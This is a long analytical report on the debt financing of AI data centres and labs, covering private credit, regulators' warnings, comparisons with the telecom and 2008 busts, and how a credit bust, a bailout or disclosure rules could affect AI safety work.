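The problem for unfinished projects such as Hyperion is that they still need new money. Moody's spending forecast for 2027 implies that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave will need to raise more than $350 billion in outside funding next year unless their cash flow grows. If lenders refused, the first result would most likely be half-built data centres, well before any default at Hyperion.

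Moody's says spending on AI infrastructure will raise the risk for the banks, private-credit funds and other investors who finance it, according to Jiemian News (界面新闻). Moody's expects companies' debt ratios and borrowing costs to rise if investment keeps outpacing cash flow, with the most strain on smaller cloud companies and AI developers. By its measure, the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026.

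**Lenders may pull back at the same time.** Private loans rarely trade, so fund managers estimate what they are worth. When one holder sells at a low price, others may have to lower their estimates the same day. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts" because investors can't tell where the risk is. A lender that can't tell a sound vehicle from a weak one may refuse to lend to either.

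By the spring of 2026, several of the largest private-credit managers had let investors withdraw only part of the money they asked for, according to Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks* (2026). In the first quarter, slightly more money left these funds than came in. The Fed's November report found that BDCs were still limiting withdrawals and losing money overall, 第一财经 reports, and BDC share prices had fallen.

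Such limits ration withdrawals. If a fund will pay out 5 percent of its assets each quarter and investors ask for 15 percent, each gets a third of what they asked for. The fund doesn't have to sell loans in a hurry, which protects the investors who stay. But savers who hear about the limit may decide not to invest, which leaves the fund with less to lend.

The connection to AI debt is indirect. BDCs hold some of the riskier data-centre debt, but they also lend to many other businesses, and their investors may be leaving because of those loans. An AI project could still lose a lender this way, since a fund short of cash cuts back on new loans of every kind. In May, the Fed judged the risk from withdrawals "limited and manageable", but said some borrowers could find it harder to get credit.

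If tenants left or projects failed, the companies behind the vehicles would have to pay on their guarantees. The Fed counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay commitments at the five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia, on top of more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started. These seven companies have about $800 billion of recorded debt. If a tenth of the $2 trillion came due unexpectedly and they borrowed to pay it, that debt would rise by a quarter.

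This sum is deliberately rough, because the Fed's totals are undiscounted maximums and a company that pays under a take-or-pay contract gets computing capacity in return. But if a guarantee were called, it would affect investors who have never bought a private note. Lichtenberg reports that advanced computing accounted for less than 6 percent of the investment-grade bonds that American non-financial companies issued in 2023 and about 31 percent in 2026. An ordinary bond fund now holds a good deal of this debt, and the fund would lose value if the hyperscalers' credit weakened.

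The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, or about 8 percent of investment-grade issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This share looks much lower than the Fed's because the Bank counts only hyperscalers and compares their bonds with issuance by companies worldwide. The Fed includes other advanced-computing borrowers and leaves out bonds issued by banks and other financial companies, so it divides by a far smaller total.

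### What the authorities have concluded

Official warnings became more specific during 2026. On 6 May, FSB (2026) called private credit untested in a long downturn and listed its links with banks, borrower quality and opaque valuations as weaknesses. It estimated the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns on private credit vulnerabilities* (2026). The Guardian reports that the FSB also warned that a sharp fall in AI valuations or a shortage of electricity could cause large credit losses.

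The outright default rate in private credit is only about 1 percent, but a lender can avoid recording a default by accepting late or reduced payment. John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, found the picture "more concerning" once such cases are counted, according to Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous*.

The Bank of England said in July that vulnerabilities in private credit and other risky markets had persisted and in some cases intensified since December (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026). By 26 November, it was describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The Bank put the potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at a little over $4 trillion.

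The Bank of England's $4 trillion is closer to the Fed's $3 trillion than it appears, because the Bank's total includes debt the companies have already issued (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). Adding the $800 billion of recorded debt to the Fed's count gives at least $3.8 trillion, though for a slightly different group of companies. Neither the Bank's figure nor the Fed's is a forecast of losses.

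The Fed's November report called the banking system sound and resilient and rated funding risks across the system as moderate. But it also said that large technology companies might have to absorb losses from weaker firms, so their balance sheets understate what they could lose. Three days later, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said its staff had begun modelling scenarios ranging from an AI-driven boom to a disappointment.

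Investors were more worried. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 20 of 23 market contacts (87 percent) named AI among the leading threats to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. The sample is small, and several respondents had AI-driven cyberattacks in mind as well as debt. Widespread worry is also ambiguous evidence, because investors who see a danger may already have reduced their holdings, or they may all be ready to sell on the same bad news.

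Central banks have a reason to understate dangers, because an alarming statement could trigger the sell-off it warns about. They also warn of vulnerabilities nearly every year, and most years pass without a crisis. The data in their reports on who holds which assets is more useful than the warnings, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considers this data inadequate and has asked national authorities to close the gaps and agree on definitions.

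Studies define private credit differently. Zou's survey excludes debt secured on real assets, which probably rules out many data-centre loans, while OFR (2026), from a research office in the US Treasury, includes lending to infrastructure projects. Low default rates reported for private credit may therefore be based on loans to businesses such as dental chains and software firms, rather than loans for data centres.

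### The telecom bust and the 2008 crisis

In the late 1990s, telephone companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and equipment makers lent them money to buy the equipment. Lucent, an American manufacturer, agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a young telephone company. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, so Lucent lost a customer and faced a bad loan at the same time. Across the industry, companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed.

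The vehicles that banks kept off their books before 2008, by contrast, failed because of how they funded themselves. They held mortgage securities lasting many years but funded them with short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. When mortgage losses appeared in the summer of 2007, lenders stopped renewing the loans, and the sponsoring banks had to provide the money or take the assets back. Citigroup alone took on about $49 billion of these assets that December.

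| Feature | Telecom, 2000–02 | Mortgage vehicles, 2007–08 | AI vehicles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers finance their customers | Yes, with loans | No | Yes, mostly with guarantees |
| How long the vehicles' or companies' debt lasts | Mostly years | Weeks or months | Mostly 5 to 24 years |
| Who pays in the end | Customers of indebted new networks | Home-owners | Customers of hyperscalers and labs |
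| Household borrowing involved | Little | A great deal | Little |

Supplier finance has returned on a far larger scale, with up to $42 billion of loans from Broadcom to Anthropic and up to $118 billion of guarantees from Nvidia. The Fed also pointed to the shares that hyperscalers and chip designers own in the smaller companies they support, an arrangement Yicai calls "circular financing". Lucent's loan to Winstar carried the same wrong-way risk.

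The AI boom has so far had richer backers than the telecom boom. The Fed observed that hyperscalers' strong cash flow reduced their need to borrow until this year. Many of the new telephone companies, by contrast, depended on borrowing from the beginning. Demand also looks different, since Anthropic has been paying high prices for extra computing at short notice. But the Fed thinks AI investment may soon grow faster than investment did in the telecom cycle, and demand for fibre also looked strong until about 2000.

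Like the 2008 vehicles, AI vehicles have a sponsor's promise of support, depend on credit ratings, and leave doubt about who will bear the loss. The most important difference is that they do not rely on short-term loans. If a vehicle's debt lasts as long as its income, the vehicle cannot fail merely because lenders become nervous.

However, long-term debt protects the vehicle but not necessarily the debt's owners. A BDC that offers quarterly withdrawals while holding ten-year notes has a version of the 2007 problem, though its limit on withdrawals keeps the problem mild. A hedge fund that bought the same notes with overnight loans would have a severe version. Hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since the Fed's data begin in 2013, but 第一财经 links this to trading in government bonds, interest-rate contracts and shares, and does not mention AI notes.

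### How strong is the case for calm?

People who expect losses to stay contained have good evidence on households and banks. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that the AI boom has not produced the broad household debt of a housing bubble, and the Fed finds that household debt relative to GDP is below its historical median. When house prices fell after 2006, millions of families owed more than their homes were worth and cut their spending. A fall in the value of AI chips would not directly put families in that position.

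Families own shares, however, directly and through their pensions. The Fed attributes part of today's high share prices to enthusiasm about AI, and the Bank of England found in July that borrowing to invest in shares had risen significantly. Share prices can also fall within hours, long before any tenant misses a payment. They dropped sharply in the autumn over doubts about AI companies, according to now 財經's *英國央行* (2026). The financial system coped with this partial test, but the Bank still thought that prices were too high on some measures.

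Private-credit funds get most of their money from their investors rather than from borrowing. This does make them safer, but the vehicles whose notes they own may have borrowed heavily. A fund with 70 percent equity can own notes from a vehicle with 2 percent equity, such as Anthropic's, and those notes can lose value quickly. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* relies partly on funds being diversified across industries, which will be less true if AI keeps taking a third of new deals. It lists links to banks, losses passed on to funds' investors, and vehicles sold to ordinary savers as possible weak points.

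High credit ratings are the least dependable part of the case. They suit tenants such as Meta and Microsoft, but part of the income behind those ratings now depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, two young companies that owe the hyperscalers and chip makers hundreds of billions of dollars. Wang and Chen wrote in May that concerns about credit-driven bubbles would become relevant if AI spending came to depend heavily on debt or circular financing. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

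On this evidence, a bust would probably resemble the telecom bust more than the 2008 financial crisis. Bondholders, insurers and shareholders would take large losses over several years, lending to weaker companies would shrink, and the big banks would survive. The damage could be worse if a recession hit the banks' other loans at the same time, or if AI notes were concentrated in a few insurers or in funds that had bought them with short-term loans. The published totals are too coarse to show either kind of concentration, and the Fed says private deals make even the amount of AI debt outstanding hard to measure.

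## What would a credit bust do to AI safety?

A bust like the telecom one would hurt lenders and shareholders first, but would also change what the labs can build and how carefully. Labs that could no longer borrow would add compute more slowly, which might give researchers more time to make advanced models safe. But a lab short of cash might cut its safety work, release barely tested models, or be sold to a careless buyer. No frontier lab has been through a credit bust, so most of this is conjecture. The best evidence comes from factories, mines, airlines and nursing homes that ran short of money.

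### Would the labs get less compute?

Epoch AI concluded in its August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on compute growth in the near term. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion, including $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google profit from each deployment, so they have a reason to keep guaranteeing the debt. Each deal that pays as planned also gives investors a track record, which should make the next deal larger and cheaper.

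This reasoning holds only if the labs' revenue keeps growing, suppliers keep carrying part of the risk, and the early deals perform as expected. A bust would probably break all three conditions at once. The case study is also a weaker test of lenders' faith in AI labs than it looks, because the $4.5 billion is only about 9 percent of the debt and most of the rest depends on promises from Broadcom or Google.

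The evidence since August is mixed. Anthropic's October deal left up to $19.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which supports Epoch AI's view. But OpenAI's revenue has barely grown in two months, and Project Jupiter's debt has lost a fifth of its value. Feeley also gives some earlier signs of weakening demand from lenders. Investors ordered nearly five times as many hyperscaler bonds as were on offer in February, but less than twice as many in July. Banks that arranged $38 billion of construction loans for Oracle's projects were taking months to sell them on. Feeley interprets the bond figures as a move towards private credit, not a general loss of appetite.

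If outside funding stopped completely, the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would have to cut their planned 2027 spending from about $1 trillion to the $650 billion or so that their cash flow covers. The lower figure is a fifth less than this year's spending, but still far more than the $400 billion or so that the hyperscalers spent in 2025. A slump would also reduce their cash flow, so the cut could be deeper. OpenAI would be hit harder because it relies on other companies' borrowing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said it could break even by "pulling back on investment", though it is unclear whether she meant existing contracts or only future ones.

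Even a large cut in new compute might not cause a long delay. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the industry has 100 units of compute and plans to add 100 next year and 150 the year after, for a total of 350. A bust cuts the additions to 60 a year, so the total after two years is 220. On the original plan, the industry would have reached 220 after about fourteen months, so the bust delays it by about ten months. The delay would help only if people used it for safety research, which the bust would also make harder to fund.

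### Would the data centres outlive their owners?

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has called the AI boom "kind of an industrial bubble" (Fortune, 2025). The usual defence of such bubbles is that investors lose their money but society keeps what they built. After the telecom bust, companies bought fibre-optic cable from bankrupt owners for a fraction of its original cost. The cable lasted for decades, and the new owners could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

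Data centres fit this pattern only in part. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about $27 billion of the cost of a $41 billion campus goes on computing equipment and $14 billion on everything else. If the chips are worthless after five years and the rest lasts thirty, the campus is then worth between $11 billion and $12 billion, a little over a quarter of its cost. The remaining value is mostly in a building with a power connection, which is valuable to anyone who can afford new chips but can't be used to train a model without them.

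For the first few years, however, the chips would still work and would be cheap. In the earlier example of a default, the racks sold for about a third of their original cost, so a lab that still had money could buy roughly three times as much compute per dollar. A bust could therefore slow the growth of total compute while giving one or two surviving labs more than they would otherwise have had. Those labs would need new investment once the chips wore out or became obsolete, so any lasting slowdown might come several years after the crash.

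### How companies short of money treat safety

The most direct evidence is about workplace injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared injury records at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with their parent companies' accounts. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, injuries the following year were about 5.6 percent higher. The increase in serious injuries was slightly larger.

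Debt might not be the cause, since badly run companies may both borrow more and hurt more workers. To separate the two, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for outside reasons: a tax holiday in 2004, the 2007–08 financial crisis, and swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially at companies with a lot of debt. Their explanation is that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Testing an AI model for rare and dangerous behaviour is easy to cut for the same reasons.

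Lenders can make a credit bust worse for safety. When a borrower breaks a condition in its loan agreement, its lenders often gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) provides evidence that the cost-cutting that follows leads to more workplace injuries. AI labs' lenders may have similar rights, but most of the loan agreements are private.

Research on mines shows why a slump could also make companies safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used three decades of prices for 16 metals to study how American mines responded to demand. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, its injury rate rose by 0.15 percent and its safety violations by 0.13 percent, because stopping work to train people or fix equipment had become more expensive. But when the price rose for a different metal, mined by another part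 of the same company, the mine's injury rate fell because it had more cash to spend and no extra reason to hurry.

If labs behave like mines, the effect on safety would depend on what caused the bust. A collapse in demand for AI would leave labs short of cash, but it would also reduce the reward for rushing out a new model. If lenders panicked while customers still wanted more AI than the labs could supply, labs would be short of cash and still have a reason to rush, which looks worse for safety. The comparison is limited because labs differ from mines and the study measured ordinary price changes, not threats to a company's survival.

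The evidence on airlines conflicts. Loren Groff reviewed it for the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (2008), after a crash that killed 20 people. The table includes three studies he covered, by Golbe, by Noronha and Singal, and by Nancy Rose (*Profitability and Product Quality*). The fourth study is by Peter Madsen, and its results are taken from the BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*.

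| Study | Airlines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golbe | Large US airlines, 1963–70 | No link between profits and accidents |
| Rose | 35 US airlines, 1957–86 | Lower profits went with more accidents, mainly at smaller airlines |
| Noronha and Singal | Airlines with rated bonds | A rating one letter lower went with about 10 percent more risk |
| Madsen | 133 US airlines, 1990–2007 | Risk was highest when profits were close to target |

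Rose suggests that the link is weaker at large airlines because government inspectors watch struggling ones more closely. But inspectors do not always respond to warnings. Before the crash that prompted Groff's review, officials had raised concerns about the airline's maintenance-related cancellations, and the safety inspectors did not change their checks.

Madsen's result doesn't fit the theory that desperate companies take the most risks. He found that accidents became less likely as an airline's profits moved away from its target in either direction. He thinks people take risks, often without noticing, when a goal is within reach. On that view, a lab that has nearly met a revenue target is more worrying than one that has missed it badly. Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to such targets.

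The nursing-home evidence is perhaps the most useful for AI labs, because the harm came from losing experienced people. *Healthcare Provider Bankruptcies* (Antill, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tracks American nursing homes after they filed for bankruptcy. The homes kept about the same number of staff and paid higher wages, but departures rose by 10 percent, and newcomers who did not know the patients took over care. The use of physical restraints rose by 77 percent, bedsores by 14 percent, and a patient's chance of going to hospital by 1.4 percentage points.

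A lab in bankruptcy might likewise keep its safety budget but lose the people who know how its models behave. Outsiders who looked only for layoffs would miss this. In the study, 94 percent of the healthcare companies kept operating through bankruptcy and afterwards, so a bankrupt lab would probably keep selling its models too.

### Have AI companies cut safety to save money?

There is no clear public case of a frontier lab cutting safety work because it was running out of cash. The nearest examples are at OpenAI, which was losing money heavily in 2026. In July, the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The following month, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI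 had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

Both reports describe a reorganisation, which could save money but might have other aims, such as making product teams responsible for their own safety work. OpenAI also paused some of its training for safety reasons that August. These changes are weak evidence of what a lab does under financial strain, but they show that a lab can dissolve a safety team when it is nowhere near bankruptcy.

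The idea that a failing lab would release a dangerous model to save itself is conjecture. It follows from Jensen and Meckling's argument that owners with little left to lose prefer gambles, but Madsen's study of airlines is evidence against it.

### Who would buy the chips and the models?

Lenders who repossess racks of AI chips want the highest price and have no particular reason to care how the buyer uses the chips. American export controls would still apply to the sale, so a Chinese company could not simply outbid Google for the most advanced chips. Buyers in other countries might face fewer obstacles. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, raises the broader possibility that a bust would speed China's rise.

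A trained model would be harder to control than a server rack because it is a file, which the buyer could copy, as could anyone who stole it while the company was losing its security staff. Bankruptcy law could also block a plan that kept a valuable model off the market for safety reasons. Antill and colleagues note that an American judge cannot approve a reorganisation if liquidation would have produced more for creditors, and such a plan might fail that test. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board was designed to resist shareholders, and it is uncertain how much it could do once creditors were in charge. The government could block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds, but it has much less power over a reckless American one.

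A bust would probably leave fewer labs, mostly owned by or dependent on companies with other income, such as Google. Fewer labs could mean less racing. With two competitors instead of six, Anthropic would also be more likely to meet the conditions under which its safety policy promises to delay a model. But safety researchers who quit in protest would have fewer places to go, and outsiders would have fewer labs to compare.

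People who follow AI policy disagree about the political effect. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects core investment in AI to survive a bust but worries that politicians would stop listening to experts who had warned of rapid progress. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues instead that weakened labs would struggle to fight off restrictions and that an angry public would demand them. Both views are guesses, but Leicht's worry is more serious if models keep improving after share prices fall, because governments would then relax at the wrong time.

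### Would the government rescue them?

Debate about a government rescue began before one was needed. On 5 November 2025, Friar said in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for data-centre chips. When asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she was worried about how long AI data centres would stay useful. She said a guarantee would greatly reduce the cost of borrowing.

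If a government guarantee let a financing vehicle borrow $100 billion at 5 percent instead of the 8.5 percent that Anthropic's unsupported notes pay, the vehicle would save $3.5 billion in interest in the first year. Taxpayers would take on the risk that lenders charge the higher rate to cover.

Friar withdrew the remark that night, saying the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout of AI.

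OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the company urged the White House in March 2025 to offer tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure. That October, nine days before Friar's interview, it asked for a 35 percent tax credit to cover AI servers and data centres, along with grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as power-grid parts. Altman's denial was about guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, so it doesn't contradict these requests. But Warren is right that support for the whole industry would help OpenAI a great deal.

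Feeley thinks the government will end up with the risk whatever anyone says now. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has said that AI labs face liabilities so large they will have to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". Feeley extends this to the lenders. Washington treats compute as a strategic asset, so he expects it to keep failed data centres running. The data centres' debt would then resemble American mortgage debt after 2008, when the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and protected their creditors.

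This argument is weakest where it moves from protecting the data centres to protecting their lenders. The government could keep a campus running by renting it from whoever bought it in bankruptcy, while the original bondholders took their losses. The government protected Fannie Mae's creditors partly because a default would have shaken banks around the world. Losses on AI debt would probably hurt banks less, so the case for repaying lenders would be weaker, unless the losses were concentrated in a few large insurers. As Dayen argues, state guaranty funds already offer those insurers' customers some protection.

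Campaigners want politicians to rule out a bailout now. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, calls on Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) make the political case for refusing in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, and Sherer urges officials to prepare to resist demands for a bailout in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Several of these pieces share authors, so they are better evidence of one organised campaign than of a wide consensus.

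The campaign also uses the word "bailout" loosely. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies the word to a bill it describes as full of favours to the AI industry. Faster permits would help companies build but would not repay anyone's losses. They might even reduce the value of existing sites, which are worth more while permits and power are scarce.

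A government that did pay could ask for something in return, such as a share of the company. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM when it began discussing public ownership of AI labs in June 2026, though no legal mechanism existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give American sovereign funds 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*), which for Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion at its May valuation. A stake would let taxpayers share the gains, which Warren asked OpenAI to promise, but it would also give the government a financial interest in fast releases.

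Antill and colleagues' proposal for failed healthcare providers is closer to what safety would need. Regulators could take temporary control of a provider, as they do with failed banks, and guarantee employees' jobs until a sound buyer appears. For an AI lab, that could mean keeping the safety and security teams in place, locking down the models, and selling only to a buyer who would keep testing them. A government would have the most power to insist on these terms before it paid.

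This is a problem for the campaigners' position as well as the industry's. Lenders who expect a rescue are less careful, so they lend more cheaply and labs build faster. That is a good reason to rule out a rescue. But Congress could break its promise not to step in within days if a crash threatened pensions or the military's access to AI, and it would then have to write the rescue's safety conditions during the emergency.

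## Could regulators use the financing to oversee AI?

A government that rescued a failing lab could impose safety conditions, but only after a crash. The financing may give it some influence earlier. Every large deal produces contracts, delivery records and lists of who owns which chips, and regulators can already demand some of these from lenders.

The idea grew out of an earlier proposal to govern AI through compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because officials can detect and count them, suppliers can withhold them, and very few companies make them. They suggested that cloud companies report their largest customers and that governments keep a registry of advanced chips. They also warned that such measures could invade privacy and concentrate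 control. Hyperscalers then paid for nearly all their chips with their own cash, so a registry would have had to rely on manufacturers and cloud companies for information. Outside lenders now keep records that a registry could also use.

### What securities law can bring out

The SEC's power to require disclosure is the best tested. Its listing rules made Anthropic disclose about $900 billion of compute commitments, the interest rate on its chip notes and Google's right to tie funding to revenue targets. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose anything similar while it stays private. The SEC's disclosure rules also don't reach most of the vehicles' debt, because the vehicles sell it in private placements. ArentFox Schiff notes that private-credit terms are confidential and largely exempt from SEC reporting.

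The SEC also doesn't judge whether a company's plans are wise. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". If a lab promised payments it could meet only by rushing out new models, it would satisfy the SEC by explaining the risk to investors.

Listing on a stock exchange makes it riskier for a lab to misdescribe its safety work, because shareholders can sue over false statements that affect the share price. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Such caution should make safety policies more accurate, but it could also make them vaguer.

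SEC staff have asked for clearer disclosure of data-centre deals but have not proposed a rule. Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant, said in May that companies were asking many questions about the deals, which "just reinforces the importance of clear disclosure", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026).

Two Democratic and two Republican senators want to go further. Their AUDIT AI Act, introduced on 19 November, would make listed companies outside the financial sector identify their AI financing vehicles and related leases and guarantees. The SEC would decide on further details, which could include each vehicle's debt and main counterparties (IANS, *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks*, 2026). It would have 180 days to write the rules (Faisal, *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt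 and Deals*, 2026).

Disclosure by AI companies' counterparties may be the most useful kind. Cape Fear Advisors traced 18 relationships between Anthropic and other companies, and in 14 of them at least one side did not name the other. If Oracle, Broadcom and Nvidia had to name their large customers and the financing vehicles they support, outsiders would learn a good deal about OpenAI even if it never listed its shares.

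The bill would do less for safety. A company would have to say whether it has an AI governance policy and publish any policy it has. But the risks that the sponsors want in annual reports are mostly commercial, such as dependence on a few compute providers and the changing cost of training. The bill's direct requirements would not apply to private labs or to the lenders.

A different Senate measure might apply to private labs. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that it would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. The FTC polices competition and consumer protection, and its authority covers private companies as well as listed ones.

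A disclosure rule about compute would help people predict what a lab will build more than another rule about money would. $1 billion would rent about 67,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year at the October 2025 price that Feeley reported, but about 49,000 at the March 2026 price. In its note on leases not yet commenced, a lab could add the power capacity it has leased, the generation of chip, and the expected start date, all of which are already in its contracts.

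The United States briefly had a rule like this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The threshold was equivalent to somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s. The reports went only to the government, so they didn't reveal the chips' locations to rivals or thieves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

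### A rule the SEC's staff relaxed

SEC staff reduced disclosure for one kind of data-centre debt while senators were asking for more. In a data-centre securitisation, an operator puts finished buildings and their leases into a vehicle, which sells notes and repays them mainly from the rent. The law firm Latham & Watkins asked the staff on 23 July 2026 how the rules applied to these deals, and the staff replied on 29 July, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*.

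The Standard's *US SEC exempts certain data center bonds from key securitization rules* reports that SEC staff agreed these notes "are not asset-backed securities". The legal definition covers securities backed by "self-liquidating" financial assets, which turn into cash within a finite time under their own terms. A car loan does this as the driver repays it, but a building does not.

Sponsors therefore no longer need to keep 5 percent of the credit risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations*. On a $1 billion deal, they can now pass another $50 million of risk to investors. Congress ordered the 5 percent rule after the 2008 crisis so that sponsors who sold bad debt would share the losses. The law firm Dechert lists other requirements that would have applied, including filings about outside due-diligence reports and a rule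 against conflicts of interest.

The immediate effect is modest. Companies issued $15.5 billion of these notes in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020, according to *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds* (Almazora, 2026). Hyperion alone borrowed more than the 2025 total. The letter has no legal force, and according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, it does not change the separate definition of a securitisation in bank capital rules.

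Chips could make it much more important. Less than two weeks after the letter, Nvidia and six financial firms announced a plan to raise $500 billion. Asked about such platforms, a lawyer quoted by Katten (2026) said that securitising a company's compute "sounds very similar to what Latham was describing". But Latham's reasoning fits chips badly. Latham argued that a data centre survives, and may even gain value, long after investors are repaid, whereas racks that last about five years will be nearly worthless by the time a five-year note is repaid.

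### What financial supervisors can demand

Supervisors can learn more about private deals than investors can, because they can question the lenders. The Fed examines large banks, and state regulators oversee insurers. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury, can compel data from financial companies. But official data on private credit are poor. OFR found that estimates of lending to private-credit funds ranged from under $100 billion to over $500 billion.

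In January 2026, a group of senators led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking him to formally investigate AI debt and have OFR collect the data (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators and had just set up a working group on AI. By June, the Treasury had not confirmed that it would investigate, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026).

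The Treasury has, however, drafted a report on what would happen if AI repeated the dot-com bust (PYMNTS, *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves*, 2026). Members of the House of Representatives questioned bank regulators about loans to private-credit firms at a hearing on 4 June (Campbell, *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*, 2026).

*Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that New York Fed officials had visited JPMorgan and other large banks to review their loans to private-credit firms. The officials asked about valuations, risk management and the quality of collateral. Such visits can uncover a badly valued loan, but the findings are normally secret.

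Insurance regulators have a stronger tool. Since January 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners has been able to override a bond's credit rating when its own analysis differs by more than three notches, Lucas reports. It could override the A+ rating on Hyperion's bonds only if it thought they deserved BBB or lower. Its review of data-centre debt covers the details that outsiders most want to see: tenants' creditworthiness, their lease exit clauses, and builders' records of delays and cost overruns.

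A lower rating would raise a lab's costs only slightly. In the earlier example, a downgrade forced an insurer to hold another $400 million of capital against $10 billion of notes. If the insurer wanted a 10 percent return on that capital, it would charge another 0.4 percentage points of interest, or $40 million a year. On the $24 billion of A2 notes behind Anthropic's chips, the same increase would come to $96 million a year, compared with the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for compute in the year to September 2027. Supervisors could have a larger effect by making lenders refuse a deal, but they would do so because of the debt's credit risk rather than the AI model's safety.

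| Source of information | Who reports | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed stress-test data | The largest banks | Their own loans, including those to private-credit funds | The Fed, in confidence |
| SEC's Form PF | Private funds | What they have borrowed, including from foreign lenders | Regulators, in confidence |
| Insurers' annual statements | Insurers | Each bond they own | Regulators and the public |
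| Fed survey of private credit | Lenders that volunteer | Lending standards and availability of credit | The public, in aggregate |
| AI Bubble Transparency Act (proposed) | Banks, insurers, funds and others | Each company's exposure to AI debt and shares | Senior lawmakers in full, the public in summary |

The first round of the Fed's new survey ran from 9 to 18 November. The Dallas Fed, which runs the survey with the New York Fed, says that participation is voluntary and that the survey groups direct lending by the borrower's earnings. An SPV with no earnings until its racks arrive fits awkwardly into those groups. The Dallas Fed expects the first results in early 2027 and a quarterly survey to follow.

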